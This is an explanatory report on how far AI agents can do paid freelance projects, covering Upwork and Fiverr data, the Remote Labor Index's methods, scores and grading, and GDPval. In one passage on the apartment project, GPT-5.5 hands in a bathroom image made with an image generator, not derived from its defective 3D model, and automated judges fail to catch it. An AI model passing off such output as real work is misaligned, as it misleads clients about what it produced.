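# AI agents and paid freelance work: measured progress, projected automation and which project types face price pressure first

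## What a freelance project is and what it means to automate one

Freelancers are self-employed people who sell their work job by job to many clients instead of drawing a salary from one employer. Much of what they sell today is computer files, such as a logo, a translated manual, a financial model or the code for a website. Clients and freelancers don't need to meet in person, and online marketplaces now connect them. Upwork, an American company, and Fiverr, an Israeli one, run two of the largest.

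A computer could, in principle, do all of the work in a project that starts with a written request and ends in files. Newer AI systems can open programs, search the web and produce finished documents, images and code. Public discussion tends to confuse three separate questions: how much freelance work these systems can do, how much of it clients actually give them, and what happens to the pay of the people who still do the rest.

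### How clients buy the work

On Upwork, a client starts by writing a job post, which is free. Upwork advises clients to include the goal, scope, deliverables, deadline, required skills, budget and what success looks like. It gives redesigning a ten-page website as an example of a clear goal. Freelancers bid with proposals that outline how they would do the job, and the client can also search the site and invite people. To choose among the bidders, the client can look at their portfolios, work history and reviews from earlier clients, and interview them by message or video. Upwork says most clients hire within three days of posting.

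Upwork contracts are either hourly or fixed-price. Under an hourly contract, the freelancer logs hours and Upwork bills the client each week. Under a fixed-price contract, the client sets milestones and funds them in advance. Upwork holds the money in escrow until the client approves the work. Upwork recommends fixed prices for jobs with a clear scope and hourly pay for jobs whose scope may change. It charges the client a fee of 3 to 10 percent, depending on the plan.

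The type of contract affects how easily automation can be tested. A fixed-price job starts with a description and ends with files that the client accepts or rejects, so it can be graded much like an exam question. Hourly work on a product that changes from week to week has no such end point, so a fair test of it is much harder to build.

Fiverr works more like a shop. Freelancers publish ready-made offers, which the site calls gigs, and the client picks one and orders it. The client then has 14 days to send the requirements, which serve as the brief. The freelancer delivers by the date on the order, and the client has three days to accept the delivery, ask for revisions or take more time to review it. If the client doesn't respond in those three days, Fiverr treats the delivery as accepted and closes the order. The client can then leave a rating, which later buyers will see. Besides single-payment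 orders, Fiverr handles milestone, subscription and hourly orders.

### The size of the market, and why researchers watch it

In April 2026, Upwork (2026) reported that its marketplace had more than 18 million professionals, 130 categories of work and 10,000 skills. The number of professionals doesn't measure how many find work, so client spending is more informative. For the second quarter of the year, Upwork (2026) reported 763,000 active clients, average spending of $5,230 per client, and $966.4 million in total spending on work over the three months. Fiverr (2026) had 2.7 million customers, who spent an average of $368 each over a year. These figures imply annual spending of about $4 billion on Upwork and $1 billion on Fiverr. Fiverr is mostly a market for small jobs. According to MarketBeat's *Fiverr International Q2 Earnings Call Highlights*, projects of $1,000 or more made up 15 percent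 of the value of completed projects.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 finished projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork, to test AI systems. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The largest took more than 100 hours and cost more than $10,000.

A lot of freelancing happens outside these sites. Upwork (2026) surveyed 2,400 skilled knowledge workers in the United States and reported that 38 percent freelance, up from 28 percent a year earlier. That is a large rise for one year, and Upwork sells access to freelancers, so it is safer to treat the survey as a sign that freelancing is common than as a measure of its growth.

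Researchers like freelance platforms because every job is a separate purchase. A firm that adopts AI may hire fewer people next year, move staff around or lay some off, and an outsider will struggle to trace any of these changes to the software. But a client who no longer needs a freelancer simply stops posting, as *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, points out. Each post also has a date, a category, a written description and usually a budget. According to the article, the data firm Vollna analyzed more than 2.2 million Upwork projects for 2025 alone.

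A drop in job posts doesn't show why clients stopped posting. A client may have turned to AI, run out of money, or rehired a designer from last year and paid her directly. When Upwork (2026) polled business leaders in December 2025, fewer than one in three described economic conditions as favourable, and a count of posts can't separate clients who are worried about the economy from clients who are using AI instead. To attribute a decline to AI, a study therefore needs a comparison group of work that faced the same economy but was less exposed to AI.

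Since April 2026, businesses have been able to use an Upwork app inside ChatGPT to describe what they need, look for freelancers and draft the job post. A client can now compare doing a job with AI to hiring a person for it in the same window.

### Agents, scaffolds and deliverables

An agent is an AI model that uses tools (files, programs, the web) to finish a task with many steps, without a person guiding each one. A chatbot can write ten slogans without being an agent, but turning a folder of photographs and a page of instructions into a finished brochure requires one.

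An AI agent combines a model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. Mazeika and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5 in two scaffolds. It completed 1.7 percent of the projects acceptably in one built around typed commands, and 0.8 percent in one that had it operate a computer through the screen, as a person would. On 240 projects that is about four successes against two, far too few to say which scaffold is better in general. But a test score measures a model and a scaffold together, so a client with a different scaffold may get different results from the same model.

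A project is one commissioned piece of freelance work, with a brief, input files, a price and a deliverable, which is the set of files the client receives at the end. For a logo, the deliverable might be a vector drawing, which stays sharp at any size, plus versions for print and the web.

Whether an agent has completed a project depends on who judges the deliverable and how. Mazeika and colleagues had human evaluators compare it with the professional's and decide whether a "reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work. This resembles an Upwork client approving a milestone, except that a real client can send the work back with comments. The standard is also demanding, since a deliverable can meet every requirement in the brief and still look amateurish. The researchers moved away from checklists for that reason.

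### Tasks, projects and occupations

A graphic designer who accepts a $200 commission for a café's logo might sketch some ideas, choose a typeface, redraw the best sketch as a vector graphic and export the files. Each of these steps is a task, and the whole commission is the project. Her occupation is graphic design, which over a year might include forty projects, some of them menus, packaging or websites, along with many unpaid hours of bidding, quoting, talking to clients and chasing invoices.

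If an agent takes over the vector drawing for the café's logo, the designer finishes sooner and the café still hires her. If an agent can produce the whole logo to the café's satisfaction, she may lose the commission. She would still work as a designer on her thirty-nine other projects, and might gain a new one fixing AI-made packaging.

An agent that does well on individual tasks may still fail at whole projects. Suppose a project takes ten steps, an agent gets each one right nine times in ten, and its mistakes are independent. The chance that it gets all ten right is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. If it gets each step right 99 percent of the time, that chance rises to about 90 percent. This example is simplified, since agents can catch some of their own errors and clients forgive some of the rest. Still, it helps explain how an agent could look nearly professional on short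 tasks but fail most whole projects, and how a modest gain in reliability could then quickly raise its score on whole projects.

Tasks can also move from one occupation to another. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) describes people using AI for tasks outside their usual occupation, and suggests that jobs could broaden while their titles stay the same. The café owner who makes her own logo would be an example. She takes on a design task and the freelance market loses a project, but a list of occupations wouldn't show either change.

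### Capability, adoption and price

Capability is an agent's ability to do a given kind of project well enough that a client would accept the work. Adoption happens when clients use the agent instead of hiring someone. Price here means what freelancers are paid for the work they still do.

A small equation helps to keep them apart. Let N be the number of logos that people want in a year, a the share they get from AI instead of a designer, and p the average price of the logos that designers still make. Designers together then earn

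E = N × (1 − a) × p

Without AI, designers earn $200,000 from 1,000 logos at $200 each. If 30 percent of clients switch to AI and the price holds, designers earn $140,000. They also earn $140,000 if nobody switches but competition pushes the price down to $140. AI capability affects these earnings only by changing the share of clients who switch (a), the price (p) or the number of logos (N), which may rise because cheaper logos may lead people to want more of them.

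Clients may use AI even for work that fails the tests. The tests require work at least as good as a professional's, but a café owner may happily accept something worse if it is free and takes a minute. A survey of 2,098 American consumers in PYMNTS's *Digital Freelancers Find More Work and New Pressure on Pay* (2026) gives some idea of how common this is. Among people who had needed digital or creative work, 57.5 percent had used AI to do it themselves and 19.1 percent had paid or hired someone. Not all of the AI output was good enough, since some buyers take it to a freelancer to fix or finish. The 57.5 percent also doesn't measure lost commissions, because many of those people would never have paid anyone.

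Price changes are hard to observe because platforms publish averages over a changing mix of work. Fiverr's spending per buyer rose 15.6 percent in the year to June 2026, while the number of buyers fell 21.9 percent. If the buyers who left mainly had small jobs, the average would rise even if prices stayed the same. Similarly, finanzen.at's *Upwork* (2026) reports that Upwork's average spending per client reached a record $5,418 in the third quarter while lower-value work was leaving the platform.

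Each of the quantities can change while the others stay the same or move in the opposite direction. For example, in tests that Mazeika and colleagues published in 2025, logo creation was among the few kinds of work on which AI output matched or beat the professional's. Yet in December of that year, new American contracts for branding and logo design on Upwork were 21 percent above the level of a year earlier (they had dropped 17 percent since November, which the company attributed to the season). Upwork (2026) also counted graphic design among the skills for which demand had held steady. The test covered only a handful of logo projects, and hiring might have grown faster without AI, but AI's capability in logo design had not stopped clients from hiring logo designers, at least that winter.

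AI adoption can change when the technology appears where clients start looking, even if the model itself has not improved. In the summer of 2026, Fiverr's chief executive, Micha Kaufman, told investors that Google had built its Gemini model into search, so more people saw AI answers and fewer clicked through to sites like his. This is imperfect evidence, because Kaufman was explaining a lowered forecast and also blamed recent model updates. A client who doesn't click through also hasn't necessarily used AI to make a logo.

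Freelancers who sell AI-made work can earn less per contract even as demand grows. Upwork reported that new contracts for generative AI and creative production rose 90 percent in a year while earnings per contract fell 13 percent. Total spending must therefore have risen by roughly 65 percent (1.90 × 0.87 ≈ 1.65). Part of the fall in earnings per contract may come from smaller jobs, and better tools presumably contributed by letting more freelancers offer the same work.

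Evidence on freelance automation covers capability, adoption and price. Tests such as the Remote Labor Index, and others built on shorter professional tasks or small paid jobs, measure capability. Economists measure adoption and price by tracking job posts, contracts and earnings on the platforms since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, but often cannot fully separate the two. Company results and surveys are mostly evidence of adoption, as is OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork that compares what people use ChatGPT for with what they hire freelancers to do. Projections of test scores are forecasts of capability. Predicting prices from them also requires predicting which clients will switch and how the freelancers who compete for the remaining work will respond.

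## Tests on complete freelance projects: the Remote Labor Index

In the Remote Labor Index, AI agents attempt freelance projects that professionals have already finished, and human judges compare the two deliverables. The main result is the automation rate, the share of projects on which the judges find the agent's deliverable at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025 and 41.3 percent in November 2026.

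The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit that studies the risks of AI, developed the index with Scale AI, an American company that supplies AI developers with data and testing. Scale AI says the two organizations chose freelance work because each project is self-contained and comes with a clear brief and a price.

### How the researchers collected the projects

Mazeika and colleagues started from Upwork's list of 64 work categories and removed those they couldn't test fairly. In each remaining category, they posted a job offering to buy samples of past work from freelancers. The 358 freelancers they recruited had on average worked 2,341 hours on Upwork, completed 89 jobs and earned $23,364 there. The researchers paid $41 for a typical sample and collected 550 projects this way. They checked that each brief was complete, replaced company names and logos with invented ones, and dropped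 projects they couldn't use. The final 240 projects also include a few dozen digital works from outside Upwork, used with their makers' permission.

These projects cover 23 of the 64 categories, including animation, 3D modelling, graphic design, audio production, architecture, game development, data analysis and translation. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $632.60. A few very large projects raised these averages far above the medians of 11.5 hours and $200. The most expensive project cost $22,500, and the whole set would cost $143,991 to commission.

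The freelancers reported the hours and prices themselves. Some prices are estimates of what it would cost to make the work again, and none are adjusted for inflation. The times look realistic, though. When the researchers checked 275 completed jobs by 60 randomly chosen Upwork freelancers, the average time was about the same as in the index.

The Remote Labor Index excludes several kinds of freelance work, which affects the score. It leaves out work that requires talking to the client, such as tutoring, and work that requires a team, such as project management. It also leaves out work that takes time to judge, such as search engine optimization, because a website may take months to climb in the search results. Judges look at everything in a web-based viewer, so desktop programs and back-end code (the part of a website that runs on a server) are excluded. Most legal work is excluded too, because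 the documents contain personal information.

Most of these exclusions probably make the index easier than the real market, since agents tend to struggle with long collaborations and changing requirements. But leaving out content writing and related categories made it harder. The researchers excluded them because AI could already do many of those projects, so including them would have revealed little about progress. If writing had made up a tenth of the index and agents could do half of it, the best score in October 2025 would have been about 7 percent instead of 2.5. The automation rate is therefore a poor estimate of how much of Upwork's work AI could do, and it isn't clear whether it is too high or too low.

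### How the judges grade a deliverable

One project in the index is an apartment redesign. The client supplies a scanned floor plan from the property register, photographs of the bathroom and some measurements. The brief asks for three bathroom designs with realistic images of each, six furniture layouts and a clean technical drawing of the apartment. It also asks for separate plans of the lighting, electrical outlets, floor finishes and toilet installation for the chosen layout. The professional who did the work reported spending 22 hours on it, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review of three such tests for the research organization Epoch AI.

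The agent gets the same brief and files, plus a list of the file types that the viewer can display. The instructions tell it not to ask any questions. When it has finished, a judge reads the brief, studies the professional's version and then opens the agent's. The judge applies the "reasonable client" standard by picking one of three ratings:

1. The agent's deliverable is worse than the professional's, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
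2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the standard for a 2 and is also better overall than the professional's.

The judge explains the rating in writing. Three judges do this independently, and the majority decides. A 2 or a 3 counts as a pass.

According to Mazeika and colleagues, judges are trained to forgive small flaws or unimportant omissions in the agent's work if the professional's version has similar ones. But if they find a flaw that makes the deliverable unusable, the project fails at once, however good the rest is. For the apartment, a floor plan that doesn't match the client's drawing would presumably be enough to fail the project. Judges have at most 20 minutes per project and took 11.4 minutes on average.

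The judges agreed with each other 94.4 percent of the time, but this is weak evidence of how well they agree about close cases. When the researchers measured agreement, the best agent passed only one project in forty. Two judges who each passed one project in forty at random would still agree about 95 percent of the time, because both would fail nearly everything. There must be many more close cases now that the best agent passes two projects in five, and the researchers expected agreement to fall as the deliverables improved.

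The researchers also reviewed every pass themselves to remove any that the judges had granted by mistake. To look for unfair failures, they regraded one deliverable from each of 50 randomly chosen projects and found none. A sample of 50 still leaves room for an error rate of up to 5.8 percent. At that rate, the judges would have missed about 14 passes across all 240 projects, more than double the six credited to the best agent. The early scores were low even allowing for such errors, but the difference between 2.1 and 2.5 percent is too small to rely on.

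### The Elo score

The automation rate counts both a nearly finished project and an empty file as failures. To measure progress among the failures, the researchers also compute an Elo score, a rating best known from chess. Judges compare two agents' deliverables for the same project, with the professional's work as a reference, and choose the one closer to what a client would accept. If both are acceptable, they choose the better one.

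The researchers then find the set of ratings that best fits all these choices. They fix the professionals' rating at 1,000 and scale the rest so that 400 points correspond to odds of 10 to 1:

odds that A beats B = 10^((A's rating − B's rating) / 400)

In 2025 the top agent was Manus, a commercial product from Butterfly Effect, with 509 points. Its 491-point gap below the professionals corresponds to odds of about 17 to 1 against it, or a chance of roughly 6 percent. That is higher than the 2.5 percent it scored, probably because each agent's single rating has to fit its results against other agents as well as against people.

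Ranking agents by Elo score sometimes changes their order. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent passed fewer projects than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 but had a slightly higher rating, so its failures were presumably a little closer to acceptable. The gap was only 13 points, though, and these comparisons are harder to judge. All the judges agreed 56.9 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent that guessing would have given. Outright contradictions, where one judge preferred the first agent and another the second, occurred in only 5.9 percent of cases.

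Mazeika and colleagues also measured performance by the dollar value of the projects. Manus passed projects worth $1,720 out of $143,991, or 1.2 percent of the value compared with 2.5 percent of the projects, so it did better on cheaper projects. A related measure, autoflation, tracks how much the cost of completing the whole set falls when each project uses the cheapest acceptable method.

### Scores from October 2025 to November 2026

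Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the official leaderboard, lists the scores up to July 2026. The July results come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The top five in the ranking dated 10 November come from *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* confirms four of those five figures, all except the one for Google's model. Anthropic makes the winning model and so has an interest in the result, but Scale AI does the leaderboard's manual grading.

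| Date of the result | Model or agent | Developer | Automation rate | Projects passed, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | Butterfly Effect | 2.5% | 6 |
| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 3.75% | 9 |
| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 4.17% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8.3% | 20 |
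| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 15.8% | 38 |
| 10 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon ("Gemini Argon 4" in the Dutch article) | Google | 17.1% | 41 |
| 10 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 17.9% | 43 |
| 10 November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 20.8% | 50 |
| 10 November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 21.3% | 51 |
| 10 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 41.3% | 99 |

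The last column is calculated from the percentages, which all correspond to whole numbers of projects out of 240. The researchers released ten of these projects to the public and kept 230 private so that developers couldn't train their models on the answers. Scale AI says that it uses only the private projects for the leaderboard, but the percentages suggest that the public ten are included too. This makes little difference to the overall results, since a model that had memorized all ten would gain at most about four percentage points.

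Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported Fable 5's initial score of 16.1 percent on 6 July in his newsletter (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*). The Center for AI Safety now gives 15.8 percent. It also says the score more than quadrupled in under eight months, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* repeated that description. Based on the scores, however, the rise is sixfold since the launch of the index, or slightly less than fourfold over Opus 4.6, the previous record holder.

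Fable 5.2 accounts for much of the latest jump. It scored 41.3 percent in November 2026, while the next-best score was 21.3 percent, still a solid gain on July. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, passed only five more projects than Fable 5 had in July, and Fable 5.2 then passed 56 more than Fable 5.1. The other leading developers' models also scored far below Fable 5.2, so its score does not represent the general state of AI agents that month.

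The table dates each score by its publication, which can be months after the agent did the work. Manus produced most of its deliverables in June 2025, four months before the researchers published its score. Fable 5.2 appeared in the ranking one day after its release, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates to 9 November. The model had to complete 240 projects, which were then graded by hand, so testing must have begun before the public could use it. The scores therefore rose over a longer period than the publication dates suggest.

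The November ranking doesn't include GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released a week later, on 17 November. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI claims that the model beats Fable 5.2 on a different test of professional work, at about 5 percent of the cost per task. The developer's own claim about another set of assignments doesn't show how the model would do on these 240 projects.

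### How the set-up changed

Agents were tested under much more favorable conditions in 2026 than in 2025. In the first round, they had a default time limit of one hour for projects that took professionals a median of 11.5 hours. Some models worked through typed commands and others through a simulated desktop. Generating a deliverable cost $2.34 on average and never more than $30.

Brand and Burnham thought the test setup had probably understated what the models could do. The time limit was short, and the agents had little relevant software. Those that worked through typed commands were given separate tools for making images, speech and video, and were strongly encouraged to use them. Their videos therefore came from Google's Veo 3, which had trouble rendering text, so a model could fail a project because of a weakness in the video tool.

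The researchers told Brand and Burnham that they had significantly upgraded the setup before testing Opus 4.5, adding software and setting a much longer time limit. They rebuilt it again for the July 2026 results. According to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic's models now run in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex CLI, the companies' own coding agents, to which the researchers added the ability to take screenshots, click and type. Each agent has a Linux computer with more than 30 professional programs, a powerful graphics processor when needed, and up to 24 hours per project. The budget is $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose higher prices would otherwise have cut many projects short.

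The researchers also added a critic, a separate agent that reviews the work as a demanding client would. It opens the files, takes screenshots and checks them against the brief. The agent doing the work then revises it until the critic approves it or the money runs out. According to the Center, agents tend to overrate their own work, and the critic improves the results.

So some of the rise in the scores comes from the set-up and some from the models. Running an older model, such as Opus 4.6, in the new set-up would separate the two effects cleanly. The July results include no such run, but the scores allow a rough guess at the split.

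The early upgrade can't have mattered much. Sonnet 4.5 passed five projects in the original set-up, and Opus 4.5 passed nine after the upgrade. That difference of four projects reflects a stronger model as well as more time and software.

The gain from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 is harder to explain because both the model and the set-up changed. Passes rose from 10 to 20, but Opus 4.6 ran in Cowork, another Anthropic product, while Opus 4.8 ran in the new set-up with the critic. Either change could account for most of the gain.

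Fable 5 passed 38 projects and Opus 4.8 passed 20 in the same set-up. Fable 5's budget was three times as large, but this was meant to offset its higher prices, and the researchers chose both budgets so that few projects would hit the limit. Most of the gap is therefore probably due to the model rather than the budget.

Fewer details are available for November. Welingelichte Kringen mentions the same 24-hour limit and a budget for each project, but doesn't give the amount. Anthropic's table labels only Fable 5.2's score "High effort". Fable 5.2 also costs less per word than Fable 5.1, so the same budget would buy more work. Unless the set-up changed a great deal between the two tests, it can't account for a jump from 43 passes to 99, so the model must have improved a lot.

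The newer set-up is a better guide to what a well-equipped agent can do today, because it is closer to how companies actually use these models. A café owner who types a request into a chatbot and takes the first answer has neither a critic nor 24 hours of computing, and may do worse than the scores suggest. The change in set-up also makes it harder to measure how fast AI is improving, because the rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent reflects both better models and a better set-up.

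### Which deliverables passed and which failed

In 2025, many agents failed at things that a careful beginner would get right. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the judges' written explanations from about 400 evaluations by type of problem. They found poor quality in 45.6 percent of the deliverables, missing parts in 35.7 percent, corrupted or unusable files in 17.6 percent, and inconsistencies between files in 14.8 percent. Some deliverables had several of these problems. One agent delivered 8 seconds of video instead of 8 minutes. Others drew childlike pictures from basic shapes, or showed a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. These percentages describe 2025 agents with an hour to work and no critic, and there is no reason to expect the same mix of problems from the models of November 2026.

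Agents' few successes in 2025 were mostly in sound and images. Agents made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment, and joined voice-overs to intro and outro music. Manus passed a project that asked for two Halloween-themed Facebook ads using a client's recipe photographs. Agents also did well at logos, written reports, collecting data from websites, and code for interactive charts.

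Most of these projects produce one or two files containing text, code, a picture or a short recording. The apartment project needs floor plans, images and a 3D model that all show the same rooms, and the agent has to open them in specialist software to check that they match. Mazeika and colleagues traced many of the failures to agents that couldn't check their own work and fix mistakes, especially in architecture, game development and web development. For example, an agent that never plays the web game it built won't notice if the game runs without errors but looks amateurish.

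The examples that the Center for AI Safety published in July 2026 show how the failures had changed. One project was to show how a client's engagement ring would look with a marquise-cut stone, which is long and pointed at both ends, instead of its rectangular emerald-cut stone. The client wanted a new 3D model and realistic images in rose and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring was much better than anything earlier models had made, and someone glancing at the pictures might well approve it. But the prongs holding the stone had a crude rounded shape that the Center called unprofessional.

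Another client wants a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company and supplies only a recorded voice-over. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed what appears to be the same project in 2025. The newer models' animations were smoother and followed the voice-over better, but Fable 5's animation still wasn't good enough.

In the third example, the apartment, the floor plans became more accurate and the 3D models more detailed from one AI model to the next. Fable 5's 3D model was the best. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator rather than from its 3D model, which was misshapen and had no surface textures. A client who looked only at the pictures would not have seen those defects.

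None of Fable 5's three deliverables would have been accepted as finished work. They show how close the best model had come on difficult visual projects, but not what the 38 projects it passed looked like, and the Center's report gives few details about those. According to the report, current models can finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they still can't transcribe music or test a real-time game by playing it. Pass rates also didn't fall on projects that took professionals longer, so a client can't assume that a short project is safe to give to a model.

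A breakdown of the 99 passes of November 2026 by project type would be useful. Welingelichte Kringen says that AI does best at sound, logos and advertisements, reports, and finding and organizing data, and it presents the jump to 41.3 percent as an improvement in such work. But its list matches the one Scale AI drew up for the launch, when the best agent passed six projects, so it can't describe the other 93. The article also says that programming often goes wrong, whereas the Center had listed coding among the things that models finish quickly. Even a full breakdown would give only a rough picture of each category, since the 240 projects are spread over 23 categories, or about ten per category on average.

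### Why an automated judge failed

Grading each new model by hand takes about 137 hours of human work, because three judges evaluate every project and each evaluation takes 11.4 minutes. The Center for AI Safety therefore built an automated judge, an AI agent that opens both deliverables in real programs, inspects them and decides whether a client would accept the tested model's version.

The researchers calibrated the automated judge on deliverables from four earlier entries: Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and a newer version of Manus. Human judges had passed 3.3 percent of these. The researchers adjusted a single threshold, in effect how highly the automated judge had to rate a deliverable to pass it, until it also passed about 3 percent. They then applied the same judge to two models whose work had not been used in the calibration.

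| Model | Human judges | Automated judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier models (used to set the threshold) | 3.3% | about 3% | about 1× |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9× |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3× |

The automated judge passed about 43 of GPT-5.5's deliverables, and the human judges passed 15. Other reasonable thresholds gave similar overestimates. However, the automated judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human judges, with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The Center for AI Safety concluded that such a judge can help track which models are better but can't measure how many projects they complete.

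It attributes this to AI judges having the same weaknesses as the AI workers. To catch GPT-5.5's fake bathroom picture, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect the actual shapes. Agents are still bad at using such programs, so the judge tends to accept the picture without opening the file.

This also helps explain why the threshold worked on the earlier models and then failed. If a deliverable is a corrupted file or a video that stops after eight seconds, an AI can see the problem without special skill. As those failures become rarer, a larger share of the remaining ones are in files that look fine, so a threshold based on obviously bad work becomes too generous.

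The critic may have made automated grading less reliable. Under the new set-up, an agent revises its work until another AI approves it. This is likely to remove flaws that an AI can detect before the work is graded, while leaving in those it can't. An automated judge would then probably miss many of the flaws that remain. The Center doesn't offer this explanation, and testing it would require grading the same model's work with and without a critic.

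Human judges could have a milder version of the same problem. They have at most 20 minutes, and Mazeika and colleagues expected better deliverables to take longer to evaluate. In 2025 the researchers could recheck every pass because there were so few. Rechecking is much more work when a single model has 99 passes. If judges now miss some hidden flaws, the newest scores are slightly too high.

### How far the score applies to real commissions

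An agent in the test has one attempt and can't ask the client questions, such as which of two layouts they prefer. An agent that failed the ring project might have got it right on a second attempt if a real client had commented on the prongs. But the test is also easier than real work in one respect, because the researchers made sure that every brief contained all the necessary information. Real clients often leave something out, and a good freelancer notices and asks. Brand and Burnham consider the complete briefs less of a distortion for freelance work than for office work, because a freelancer usually starts with little background.

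The agents were also at a disadvantage because they had to use free programs such as GIMP and FreeCAD instead of Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360, which don't run on Linux. A professional who had to switch programs for one commission would probably do worse too.

The projects may not be typical. Freelancers chose which old work to sell, for an average of $41, and presumably picked projects that were easy to package and had turned out well. The index also contains a lot of multimedia work, because the judges have to see or hear the result in a web viewer. It provides very little evidence about work such as database maintenance.

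Even on suitable projects, an automation rate of 41.3 percent is less useful to a client than it may seem, because the client has to check every result to find the roughly two in five that are acceptable. The judges needed 11 minutes even with a professional's finished version for comparison. A client doesn't have that version and may lack the skill to spot a badly drawn electrical plan. A client can judge a logo at a glance and loses little if the attempt fails, but checking the apartment project might require hiring the architect the agent was meant to replace.

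A very high score on the index wouldn't mean that whole jobs had been automated. Brand and Burnham expect that people working with agents that capable would spend less time making things and more time planning, delegating and checking, much as programmers who use coding agents already do. They wrote this in February 2026, when the best score was about 4 percent, but their argument applies at any score because every project in the index comes with a complete brief, which somebody had to write.

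Epoch AI has since tested six models, including the newest, on real tasks from its own office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Fable 5.2 was among those that fell short, although it matched or beat a professional on 99 freelance projects. The test reflects one employer's standards, and research work at Epoch has little in common with animating an advertisement.

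## Tests on shorter professional tasks and small freelance jobs

Most other tests of paid work use smaller assignments than the Remote Labor Index, and AI models do much better on some of them. In June 2026, OpenAI's chief economist said the newest models matched or beat people in about 80 percent of cases on GDPval, a test of office tasks. A few weeks later, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index passed 15.8 percent of the freelance projects. Both tests compare AI work with a professional's, so the gap must come from differences in the assignments, the grading or the set-up.

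### GDPval: office tasks from 44 occupations

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose the 44 occupations in *GDPval* from the nine sectors that each produce more than 5 percent of American GDP. In each sector they picked the occupations that earn the most in total, keeping only those in which at least 60 percent of the tasks are digital. The occupations range from lawyers and financial analysts to nurses and industrial engineers. People with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work.

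A task consists of a request, often with some files, and the professional's own deliverable. OpenAI economist Aaron Chatterji gave as examples a lawyer's brief, a consultant's pitch deck and a financial analyst's cash-flow model, according to *IA faz tarefas de escritório melhor que humanos em 80% dos casos* (2026) in the Portuguese business publication ECO. The launch scores come from a public subset of 220 tasks. The median task there takes a professional 5 hours and is worth $175. The researchers estimated the dollar values by multiplying hours by typical wages, so these aren't prices clients paid.

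The graders work in the same occupation as the person who wrote the task. A grader reads the request, opens the files and ranks two or more deliverables without being told which one a person made. Graders could sometimes guess the source, since Claude tended to write in the first person and Grok, xAI's model, occasionally mentioned its own name. One comparison takes more than an hour. The win-or-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which the grader prefers the AI's deliverable or rates the two equal.

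A model can be as good as the professionals without scoring 100 percent. If a second, equally good professional did all 220 tasks, graders would prefer her version about as often as the original, so she would score about 50 percent plus half the share of comparisons that ended in ties.

Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to that level at the launch, with 47.6 percent. It did especially well on the look of documents and slides, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. Patwardhan and colleagues list a win rate of 39.0 percent for GPT-5 in their cost analysis, where a win means the grader rated the AI's deliverable better than the professional's. If that figure excludes ties, GPT-5's win-or-tie rate was somewhat higher.

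| Date | Model | GDPval result | Who graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-4o | 12.5% | OpenAI's experts |
| October 2025 | o3 | 35.2% | OpenAI's experts |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | 39.0% | OpenAI's experts |
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | OpenAI's experts |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 1,777 points | Artificial Analysis |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1,890 points | Artificial Analysis |
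| June 2026 | "Newest models" | about 80% | OpenAI, using people or software |

The 80 percent figure is weaker evidence than the launch results. Chatterji gave it as a round number at a conference and said that either a person or a program does the grading. OpenAI's first grading program agreed with human experts 66 percent of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71 percent of the time. Scores could still be inflated despite this similar level of agreement, since the automated judge for the Remote Labor Index ranked models well but inflated the newest scores by a factor of two to three. The error on GDPval is probably smaller, because a program can read a memo more easily than it can inspect a 3D model. Chatterji also stressed that the tasks are only selected parts of office jobs.

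Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs its own tests on the GDPval tasks. GPT-5.5 led its ranking in late April 2026, and Claude Opus 4.8 had overtaken it by early June. These results confirm, independently of OpenAI, that models were still improving on these tasks. But the company's scores only rank models against each other, so they can't be converted into a win-or-tie rate against professionals.

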